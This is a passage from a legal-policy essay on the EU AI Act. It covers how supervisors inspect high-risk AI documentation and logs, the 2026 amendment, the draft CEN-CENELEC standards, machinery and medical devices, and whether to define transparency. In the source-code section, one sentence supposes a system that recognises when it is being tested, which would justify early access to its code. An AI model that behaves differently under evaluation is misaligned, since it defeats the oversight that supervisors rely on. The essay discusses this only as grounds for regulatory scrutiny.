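Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Each Member State must also set conditions for keeping it available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes, which is sensible in an industry with many start-ups.

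The Act is weaker on logs. Article 12, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, requires high-risk systems to be capable of automatically recording events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's own monitoring. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. The maker of a credit-scoring system might reasonably log every score with its inputs, or might log little more than crashes and warnings and argue that those were the relevant events.

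Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Banks keep theirs with the records that financial law requires, which may have to be kept longer. Employers have no equivalent requirement, so if a rejected job applicant complained after eight months, the authority could read how the provider had tested the system years earlier but might find no record of what the system did with her application.

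Under Article 21, the supervisor can make a reasoned request for all the documents needed to demonstrate compliance, in an official EU language she can easily understand, and for the logs the provider controls. The provider must therefore be able to prove compliance, and the supervisor does not have to guess which document would show non-compliance.

Article 74(12) gives her full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data where relevant and necessary for her tasks, remotely if appropriate. She could use the test data to recalculate the provider's error rates for men and women instead of relying on the provider's account. Under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general market surveillance law, she can also inspect premises without notice, obtain a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it.

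Source code is the last stage. Article 74(13) requires a reasoned request and sets two further conditions:

- she needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements; and
- tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

The machinery law has the first condition but not the second. The stricter rule makes sense for AI, because data will usually reveal more than code, and most authorities lack the skills to read code. The rule could also let a provider delay by always proposing another test. The word "insufficient" limits that risk, because a supervisor could ask for the code without running every remaining test if, for example, the system seemed to recognise when someone was testing it.

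Article 78 protects the information that authorities collect. They must respect trade secrets, including source code, request only data that is strictly necessary, secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are themselves the providers, their technical documentation stays on their premises, and only staff with the right security clearance may see it. Security may justify this, but it limits outside scrutiny most where the state has the most power over individuals.

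The 2026 amendment left Articles 12, 18, 21, 74 and 78 alone. It changed the rules around them in four main ways:

- **Smaller companies.** Small mid-cap companies, which have outgrown the definition of small and medium-sized ones, may now also supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form. Notified bodies must accept it.
- **Equality bodies.** Under Article 77, authorities that protect fundamental rights now request material through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. They keep any power to approach companies directly under other laws. If the documents do not settle whether a breach occurred, they can still ask for a technical test of the system.
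- **The Commission's AI Office.** It gained sole responsibility for certain systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Its officials can enter premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also order a company to give access to an AI system and to preserve data.
- **Older systems.** The high-risk rules will not cover a credit-scoring system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly after that date. The European Union also clarified that new units of an existing model benefit from this exemption if the design stays the same.

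The exemption for older systems could matter more than any power of entry. For several years, the most widely used scoring systems may have no Annex IV file that the supervisor can request under the AI Act. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case, but private banks have no such deadline.

### A provider that publishes much and can prove little

Suppose the scoring company publishes more than twice as much about its system as most competitors do. Its 60-page transparency report includes a model card, a diagram of the neural network, and error rates of 9% for salaried applicants and 21% for the self-employed. Its website has a tool that shows applicants how different data would change their score.

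The supervisor asks for the test data behind the two percentages, the version of the model that scored a particular applicant in March, and the name of the person who approved its release. The company has retrained the model four times and overwritten each earlier version. The consultant who ran the tests kept the data on his own laptop and has since moved abroad. The company therefore can't show that anything in the report is true, even if all of it is.

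If the law required only "transparency", the company could plausibly argue that it had complied because its 60 pages told the public everything it knew. The supervisor would have to persuade a court that transparency includes being able to prove what one says. Recital 27 mentions "appropriate traceability", which would help her a little, but it is not binding. Under Articles 11 and 18, she can establish a breach without arguing about what transparency means, because Annex IV requires signed test reports and the company has none.

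The word "transparency" would also cause trouble because it does not specify who should receive the information. A company could assume that it might have to show applicants and competitors anything it owed the supervisor. It would then have good reason to resist handing over source code, and a court worried about trade secrets might read the duty narrowly for everyone. If the law names the authority as the recipient, it can demand much more, because the material goes only to that authority.

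A large volume of material can also hide a gap. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* warns that comprehensive documentation can mislead if it describes a version of the system that is not in use, and that burying information could lead to sanctions. Its example is a hospital that changes the model behind a diagnostic tool without updating the file. The authority might then order safeguards for a model the hospital no longer uses.

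### What is left to import

Inspection is the most fully drafted of the four duties in the AI Act. The Act specifies who keeps the material, who may see it and under what conditions, and what the documentation must contain. Its one clear weakness, compared with other laws, is its treatment of logs.

| Law | What the firm keeps | For how long | How the authority gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU medical devices | Technical documentation | 10 years, or 15 for implants | Request or inspection |
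| US medical devices | Design, production and quality records | Expected life of the device, and at least 2 years | Entry to the factory, or request |
| EU machinery | Technical documentation, with code where relevant | 10 years | Reasoned request |
| US securities | Accounts in reasonable detail | Not stated in the provision | Usually an investigation |
| EU high-frequency trading | Orders, cancellations and quotations | 5 years | Request |
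| AI Act, documentation | Annex IV file | 10 years | Reasoned request |
| AI Act, logs | Relevant events | At least 6 months | Reasoned request |

Trading law offers a model for the log contents that Article 12 leaves unspecified. For systems that help make decisions about people, Article 12 could require the log to record the time, the system version, the input data, the output and anything a person did to change the result. The supervisor could then reconstruct a refusal as a financial regulator reconstructs a trade.

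Five years would be a long time to keep the logs, because they would contain the finances of people who never became customers. A better model is Regulation B in US credit law, which generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications and related records for 25 months after notifying the applicant of a decision. Storage would cost little, since a million applications a year at two kilobytes each would take up about four gigabytes over that time. The privacy and security risks are a greater concern, but encryption and restricted access would reduce them.

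The definition of "reasonable detail" would need to change before it could go into the Act. Prudent managers keep the records they need for their own affairs, and a scoring company might prudently track its sales and server failures without comparing its scores for men and women. The test in MiFID II is better because the records must be good enough for the supervisor. An AI version could read: "Records are in reasonable detail if a competent person who did not work on the system could use them to reconstruct an output and assess whether the system met the requirements of this Regulation." Applying this test would still require judgement, but an authority could try it by giving the records to such a person.

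Two other improvements could be borrowed from elsewhere in the Act. Article 74(13) refers to source code, but a neural network's code may run to only a few hundred lines, while its behaviour depends on millions of trained weights. Annex VII already allows notified bodies, as a last resort, to examine the trained model and its parameters, and market surveillance authorities should have the same express right. They should also have the AI Office's power to order access to a system and the preservation of data. Without the power to order preservation, logs might be deleted while a national supervisor who received a complaint in the fifth month was still drafting a request for them.

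## Whether and how the definitions can enter the AI Act

A supervisor cannot hold a scoring company to the record-keeping test from trading law unless the AI Act or an instrument adopted under it includes that test. Courts will not read the test into the Act themselves, because a definition in one EU law does not automatically apply in another, even when both use the same word.

The classic example is "worker". In 1993, María Martínez Sala, a Spanish citizen living in Germany, applied for a German child-raising allowance. The Bavarian authorities refused, and her case depended partly on whether she was a worker. One EU regulation, on free movement, covered people who did paid work under someone else's direction. Another, on social security, covered anyone insured against even a single risk, with or without a current job. In *Martínez Sala* (1998), the Court of Justice held that "there is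 no single definition of worker in Community law", because the meaning depends on the area of law. She had last had a job in 1989, so she might have been a worker under the social security regulation but not the free movement one.

The Court more readily gives a term the same meaning across closely related laws. In *Football Association Premier League* (2011), it held that concepts in a group of copyright directives had the same meaning unless the legislature had intended otherwise. A device manufacturer could use this reasoning to argue that "instructions for use" means much the same in device law and the AI Act. That argument would not help with "transparent", which device law does not define either. Device law requires instructions that the intended user can readily understand, but a court cannot impose that duty on a scoring company for the sake of consistency. Regulation B is a US rule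 and has no standing in EU law.

### Six legal routes

| Route | Who adopts it | Legal effect | Could it settle "sufficiently transparent" in Article 13? | Could it settle "explanation" in Article 86? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Binding | Yes | Yes |
| Delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Binding, within the power given | No, but it can change what the technical documentation must contain | No |
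| Common specification | Commission, with a committee of Member States | Compliance creates a presumption of conformity | In practice, for those who follow it | No |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, with a citation by the Commission | Compliance creates a presumption of conformity | In practice, for those who follow it | No |
| Guidelines | Commission | Not binding on courts | It can suggest a reading | It can suggest a reading |
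| Court ruling | Court of Justice | Binding on national courts | Yes, if a suitable case arrives | Yes, if a suitable case arrives |

Only an amendment could add definitions to Article 3 or rewrite the duties. The 2026 amendment shows that the legislature can move quickly. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have begun to apply.

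It also shows that people who ask for a clearer definition may get a narrower duty. The European Union rewrote the definition of "safety component" because the old one was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. The legislature then added paragraphs to Article 6 to exclude components used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, and to bring back any whose failure would endanger health and safety. Providers might welcome a definition of "transparent" for the same reason. Reopening Article 13 to strengthen it would also give others a chance to weaken it, as happened to the AI literacy duty.

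A delegated act can amend or supplement only the non-essential parts of a law, and only where the legislature has given the Commission that power. The AI Act does not let the Commission change Article 3, 13 or 86, but it does let the Commission update Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, in light of technical progress. Annex IV already requires an assessment of the technical measures that help deployers interpret output. The Commission could add the results of tests with users to the list. A company would not have to reach any particular result, but an inspector could see, for example, that 11 of its 15 loan officers had misread the score.

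The 2026 amendment created another power that could matter more. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that specify where product legislation already gives an "equivalent or higher level of protection" compared with Articles 9 to 15 or 17 to 25 of the AI Act. In those cases, the Commission may limit the AI Act's duties, so long as overall protection does not fall. The power covers the products in Section A of Annex I, including toys and medical devices, but not credit scoring or recruitment.

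The Commission will therefore have to compare the information duties in these laws one by one. For the software that marks fractures on X-rays, it could reasonably decide that the device rules on the manufacturer's address or the intended purpose are enough. That would be harder to justify for training data or error rates for particular groups, which the device rules on instructions do not mention. A product-law definition could enter the AI Act this way without any change to Article 3, because the device duty would replace the AI Act's.

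Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications in place of missing or inadequate standards, for example if the standards bodies miss their deadline or deliver a standard that deals poorly with fundamental rights. A provider may depart from a common specification but must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission whether it would use such specifications to replace inadequate AI standards.

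Common specifications are becoming more normal in product law. The machinery regulation already provides for them, and a European Commission proposal would change how several product regulations, including that one, treat them. Negotiators reached a deal on the proposal on 9 June 2026, and the Member States' representatives confirmed it on 26 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Offer letter to the European Parliament* (2026). Common specifications have an advantage for questions of fairness because the Commission, which adopts them, answers to Parliament. But the Commission has less technical expertise than the standards committees and would probably have to rely on theirs.

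Standards and common specifications cannot cover Article 86, because they create a presumption of conformity with the requirements for the design of high-risk systems, whereas Article 86 requires the bank to answer an applicant. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act lists transparency for users and human oversight among the subjects on which the Commission has requested standards, but not explanations to affected persons. A definition of "clear and meaningful explanations" would therefore have to come from the legislature, the Commission's guidelines or the Court.

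The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 but sets no deadline. Work on classification has come first. The consultation on draft guidelines about which systems are high-risk closed on 23 June 2026, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal study of human oversight and penalties. Under the draft, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer who cannot overturn its output. Guidelines for AI in Annex I products, due by 1 August 2027, are supposed to explain how a manufacturer can fit the AI Act's requirements into the risk and quality management it already does under product law.

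*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* treats this approach to oversight as a standard of capability, and expresses doubt that a regulator can verify capability any better than a client can. That doubt is fair if the regulator reads only the provider's description of its reviewers. She would have something to verify if the reviewers were tested on catching wrong outputs.

The Court of Justice can interpret the terms with more authority than any guideline, but only when a national court refers a case. A reference takes about a year and a half on average, on top of the time already spent in the national court. The GDPR applied from May 2018, and the Court explained in February 2025 what the regulation requires of an explanation. On a similar schedule, a ruling on Article 13 would arrive in 2034. The Court's interpretation normally applies from the date the provision took effect, so a company could learn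 in 2034 that a screen it designed in 2027 had never been transparent enough.

### The draft standards

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, have given the subject to a joint committee, JTC 21. The committee has divided the relevant standard, 18229, in several ways. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) still lists logging, transparency and human oversight together as Part 1. In March 2026 the Serbian standards institute, ISS, registered a Part 3, *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), covering transparency and human oversight. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed logging, transparency and human oversight as three separate parts, all still under development.

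This division is close to the one between inspection, disclosure and interpretation. It also matters in practice because each standard has an annex linking its clauses to requirements in the AI Act, and a company gets the presumption only for the requirements that annex covers. The maker of the credit-scoring system would probably need Parts 2 and 3 to show that a loan officer can interpret a score.

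The logging draft is the most informative about definitions. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* copies "provider", "deployer" and "instructions for use" from the AI Act almost unchanged. For "traceability", which the Act uses but does not define, the committee took a general definition from its quality management standard and added a note that, for Article 12, it means the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". "Sufficient" is no more precise here than in Article 13, but the committee specifies the reader and the purpose. A competent authority or provider must be able to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

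With such a definition, a supervisor could check whether the model that scored an applicant in March was the one the company had approved, though she might still be unable to tell why the score was 512. The note shows how a committee can clarify a vague word in the Act by specifying a recipient and a test, and a committee could do the same for "transparent".

The draft also addresses how long logs must last, a weak point in the Act. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, providers must arrange for the logs to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A rejected candidate who complains after eight months might benefit from this rule, but the provider could argue that losing a job opportunity is reversible because she can apply elsewhere.

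Part 2, on transparency, was still a draft in November 2026. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, its scope includes terminology as well as requirements. In the meantime, people explaining the subject borrow definitions from elsewhere. *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering and testing association VDE, takes its definition from an ISO/IEC report on software testing, in which transparency is the "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data used". That definition would suit an inspector but would be a poor one for Article 13, because the loan officer could have full access to the algorithm and still misread the screen.

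Part 3 is further along. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a section on terms for human oversight and clauses on testing for automation bias, interpreting outputs and training the people who oversee a system. The clauses on interpretation and training take up about one of the document's 29 pages, while remote biometric identification gets roughly two. One page leaves little room for different tests for credit, exams and recruitment, though a short clause may still be a good one.

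Another definition, proposed at a workshop at the British AI Standards Hub, describes interpretability as the "ease with which a stakeholder can comprehend in a timely manner" a system's objective, the reasons for its behaviour, whether it is working properly, and how different inputs could change the outcome. The words "in a timely manner" are an improvement on most definitions, because an officer with eight minutes per file needs to understand the system quickly. But the definition combines reading an output with knowing the reasons for it, so a court that adopted it would make it harder to separate interpretation duties from explanation duties.

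Germany also has its own specification, *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (Meyer-Vitali, Martin Pena and colleagues, 2026), which treats transparency as one of the basic characteristics of a trustworthy system. It is a DIN SPEC, which a group can produce faster than a full standard. A company may find it useful, but following it creates no presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

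The logging draft reached the public comment stage more than 15 months after its due date, and the committee plans to publish the final version at the end of May 2027, about six months before the Annex III rules apply. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on delayed AI standards if the comment stage ends positively. They will address the comments in the next version. If a bank pointed out in August that a definition did not work, the committee could therefore publish the definition anyway and correct it later. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary.

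### Machinery as the live case

When the 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, most of the AI Act stopped applying directly to AI that is high-risk because it is machinery or a safety component of machinery. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP, explains that this should spare manufacturers from having to assess an AI safety component under one law and the complete machine under the other.

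The requirements return through the machinery law, because the Commission will add new health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to that law's own Annex III. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Under Article 8 of the machinery law, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, they must also reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this to four, so the Commission would have to adopt the text by early April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. Manufacturers might then have only days to comply after learning that neither institution had objected.

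The Commission has to make sure that Article 13 is "reflected", but it cannot just copy the sentence. Most of the words do not fit a machine:

| Article 13(1) | Difficulty for machinery | A possible version for a warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| "their operation" | Could mean the software or the movement | The robot's next movement and the reason for it |
| "sufficiently transparent" | No test | Workers in a trial notice and understand the signal in time |
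| "deployers" | The danger is to individuals, not the company that runs the warehouse | Operators and anyone working nearby |
| "interpret a system's output" | The output may be a movement | Know where the robot is about to go |
| "use it appropriately" | Nobody "uses" a robot that is reversing towards them | Step aside, stop the robot or clear the aisle |

The test could even be a measurement. If a worker needs three seconds to notice a signal, understand it and step aside, a robot reversing at 1.5 metres a second will cover 4.5 metres in that time, so the signal must appear while the robot is still farther away than that. An inspector could check this with a stopwatch and a tape measure, after agreeing with the manufacturer on how fast a tired worker reacts.

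The second sentence of Article 13(1) cannot be carried over directly into machinery law. It requires a degree of transparency that helps providers and deployers meet their obligations under the AI Act, but deployers of these machines no longer have such obligations. The list of provisions that the Commission must reflect also does not include the deployer's duties in Article 26. The Commission could refer instead to an employer's duties under workplace safety law, or omit the sentence.

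Transparency could also receive less attention than requirements that are easier to restate. The Northern Ireland government has to follow these changes because many EU product rules still apply there. Its Department for the Economy (2026) published a summary that lists risk management, data governance, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring and incident reporting among the obligations that must carry over, but does not mention transparency or human oversight. However, the list is only illustrative, and the Commission must cover both requirements.

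Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers that follow the AI Act's harmonised standards are presumed to meet the new machinery requirements. JTC 21's work on those standards may therefore define transparency for robots before anyone writes a standard specifically for them. Conversely, if the Commission produces a good test for machines, drafters of AI Act guidelines would have an official example of how to make Article 13(1) measurable, although the test would not bind anyone outside machinery law.

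### Medical devices under two laws

The Commission's December 2025 proposal to simplify the device rules would also move medical devices to Section B. Parliament and the Council have not adopted it, and their 2026 amendment moved only machinery. For devices they chose a milder solution, Article 2(13), which lets the Commission exempt them from individual duties that device law already covers.

MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, argues that the two laws duplicate each other and that a shortage of notified bodies could delay useful products. Testing organisations, including Germany's TÜV bodies, have generally favoured common AI rules across sectors, because a system can be biased or unpredictable in ways that older product laws do not explicitly address. They have a commercial interest in more testing, but that interest is smaller here than it might seem, because a notified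 body already has to examine most medical AI under the device rules.

The text of the 2026 amendment supports the industry's worry about capacity more than its complaint about duplication. The European Union describes the AI Act as complementing product law on risks such as bias, poor robustness and lack of transparency, without duplicating it. It also makes the AI requirements part of the existing device assessment, so a manufacturer does not face two separate assessments, and gives notified bodies a single application procedure. But notified bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, barely six months before the rules apply to devices.

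Until the legislature decides, the fracture software comes under both laws. In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together national device authorities, and the AI Board, a body of Member State representatives, published guidance on the overlap between the laws. The guidance, MDCG 2025-6, treats them as complementary. A device with AI is high-risk under the AI Act if it needs a notified body, which usually means class IIa or above. High-risk status does not raise the device's class under device law. The manufacturer can keep a single set of technical documentation and integrate the AI requirements into its existing quality system.

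This helps with the paperwork but leaves the different terms in place. The same instructions must be readily understood by the intended user under device law and comprehensible to the deployer under the AI Act. A sensible manufacturer would write the instructions for the radiographer and assume that the hospital could understand them too. If devices later moved to Section B, the Commission would have to restate Article 13 for them as well. That would be easier than for robots because device law already names the reader and has a tradition of testing with users.

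### Obstacles to copying

Product-safety law mainly protects people who use a product or are near it, whereas most Annex III systems affect people who never see them. This contrast can be exaggerated, since a patient does not operate the fracture software either. But the patient and the radiographer both want the right diagnosis, while a bank and an applicant weigh some mistakes differently.

Suppose the bank earns €1,500 on a €15,000 loan if the borrower repays and loses €9,000 if the borrower defaults. It breaks even when the chance of default is about 14% (1,500 divided by 10,500), so it will refuse anyone with a higher chance. Of the applicants just above the line, about 86 in 100 would have repaid. An officer who refuses them all has interpreted the score correctly and, from the bank's point of view, used it appropriately. A test copied from product law, based on whether the user avoids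 harmful mistakes, would have to specify that a wrongful refusal also counts as harm.

The standards committee has started to do this. The logging draft, as shown by iTeh Standards, defines harm to include interference with fundamental rights, whether economic, psychological or of another kind, even if the person is unaware of it. A woman whom a scoring system marked down because of her sex would therefore have suffered harm even if she never found out. Such harm is much harder to test for than an injury. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites an analysis by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which found that no other product standards of this type have to incorporate fundamental rights, and that this creates new difficulties for the bodies that assess conformity.

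Those bodies will assess few Annex III systems in any case. The European Union notes that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III category for which outside assessment can be required, and even their providers can often avoid it by following harmonised standards. Providers of credit, recruitment and education systems assess their own systems. Device law can use a phrase such as "readily understood" partly because an independent body may read the instructions before a product goes on sale. If the AI Act copied the phrase, a credit-scoring company would decide whether its own manual met that standard.

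Copying definitions is still useful when companies assess themselves. Many toy manufacturers also assess their own products, and this works well enough for the height of letters on a warning because anyone can measure it afterwards. A company that judges its own work needs a precise test more than a company with an outside assessor does. This is a reason to copy definitions with tests that an authority can repeat, and to be wary of those that depend on an expert's opinion.

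Credit law has a different limitation, which is that it assumes one decision, made at one time, based on factors that someone can count. An employer might fill a post using an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps on its own. The agent writes the advertisement, reads 300 CVs, searches for candidates online, emails some of them questions and sends ten names to a manager. If one candidate never hears back, the agent may never have decided to reject her. It might have put her aside at the second step to look for more information and not come back to her.

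A drafter could partly solve this problem by treating the failure to put someone forward as a decision. The logging draft would help because its definition of an "event" already includes an expected change that does not occur, and events can form a causal chain. The log could then show that the candidate dropped out when the agent failed to find a reference online, which would give her a specific reason that she could correct.

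Reasons inside a single step are harder to find. If a language model ranks a candidate lower because her CV came last in the pile, that is the actual reason, but no employer would think to put it in a letter. The employer would have to test for such effects, for example by shuffling the CVs and ranking them again. If her position moved from 8th to 40th, the employer would learn that the ranking was unreliable, but not why she came 40th.

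Some employers could avoid the problem by using the model only to extract facts from each CV, such as years of experience and qualifications, and then ranking candidates with a fixed points system. The reasons would be countable again, and a candidate could see if the model had misread four years of experience as one. The ranking would no longer reflect anything the model had noticed that the points system left out. That would make the ranking worse for some posts, but for others it would remove much of what made it unfair. Drafters can therefore copy credit law for systems with this structure, but an open-ended agent would need a different duty or a different design.

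### Whether to define the words at all

The AI Act is meant to be technologically neutral so that it also covers future systems. Definitions can work against this. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI partly through a list of techniques, including machine learning and statistical methods, which the Commission could update. The legislature dropped the list and defined an AI system by what it does, mainly inferring from its input how to generate outputs. A definition of transparency that required access to weights or a particular explanation tool would probably become outdated too. The software-testing definition that VDE uses, which focuses on access to the algorithm, already fits large models poorly.

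Defining a word does not necessarily end disputes about it. The Act defined "AI system", yet the Commission still had to publish guidelines in February 2025 on what the definition meant. A definition can also help companies that want to do the minimum. If the Act defined interpretable output as a score shown with its margin of error, a company could comply by printing the margin in pale grey at the bottom of the screen. Under the present wording, an authority could object that the officer still does not understand the score.

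These objections are strong against some definitions, particularly those that describe a technique or a fixed piece of content, but weaker against those that describe what a person can do. US lenders have had to give specific reasons since the days of paper files, and the rule still applies to scorecards and machine learning without a new definition of "reason". Complex models have made the rule harder to comply with, but they haven't made it unclear. A duty to ensure that a loan officer can tell a borderline score from a clear refusal would also still apply if the model changed.

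The Act could remain technology-neutral while naming the intended user, the affected person and the authority as the readers of different kinds of information. The legislature would have to decide only who must be able to do what. The details that go out of date fastest, such as sample sizes and maximum error rates, could go into common specifications or standards, which are easier to revise than the Act.

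The argument for waiting has some force, because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 and nobody yet knows which ambiguities will cause real trouble. Definitions written now might solve the wrong problems, and experience with machinery will soon show how well Article 13 can be restated for one sector. But companies are already designing the systems they will sell in 2028, and changing a screen is cheaper before thousands of loan officers have learned to use it.

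If Parliament and the Council do not define the terms, others will, probably JTC 21 first, then the Commission, and the Court some years later. The European Ombudsman has pointed out that harmonised standards are part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights, and has recorded complaints that the public cannot see JTC 21's agendas, minutes or membership. The Commission told the complainant that the minutes "cannot be shared broadly with the general public", because of data protection and copyright. DIN sells the draft on human oversight from €105.20. A rejected job applicant who wanted to comment on how well a recruiter should understand her ranking would have had to know that the draft existed, buy it and respond within two months.
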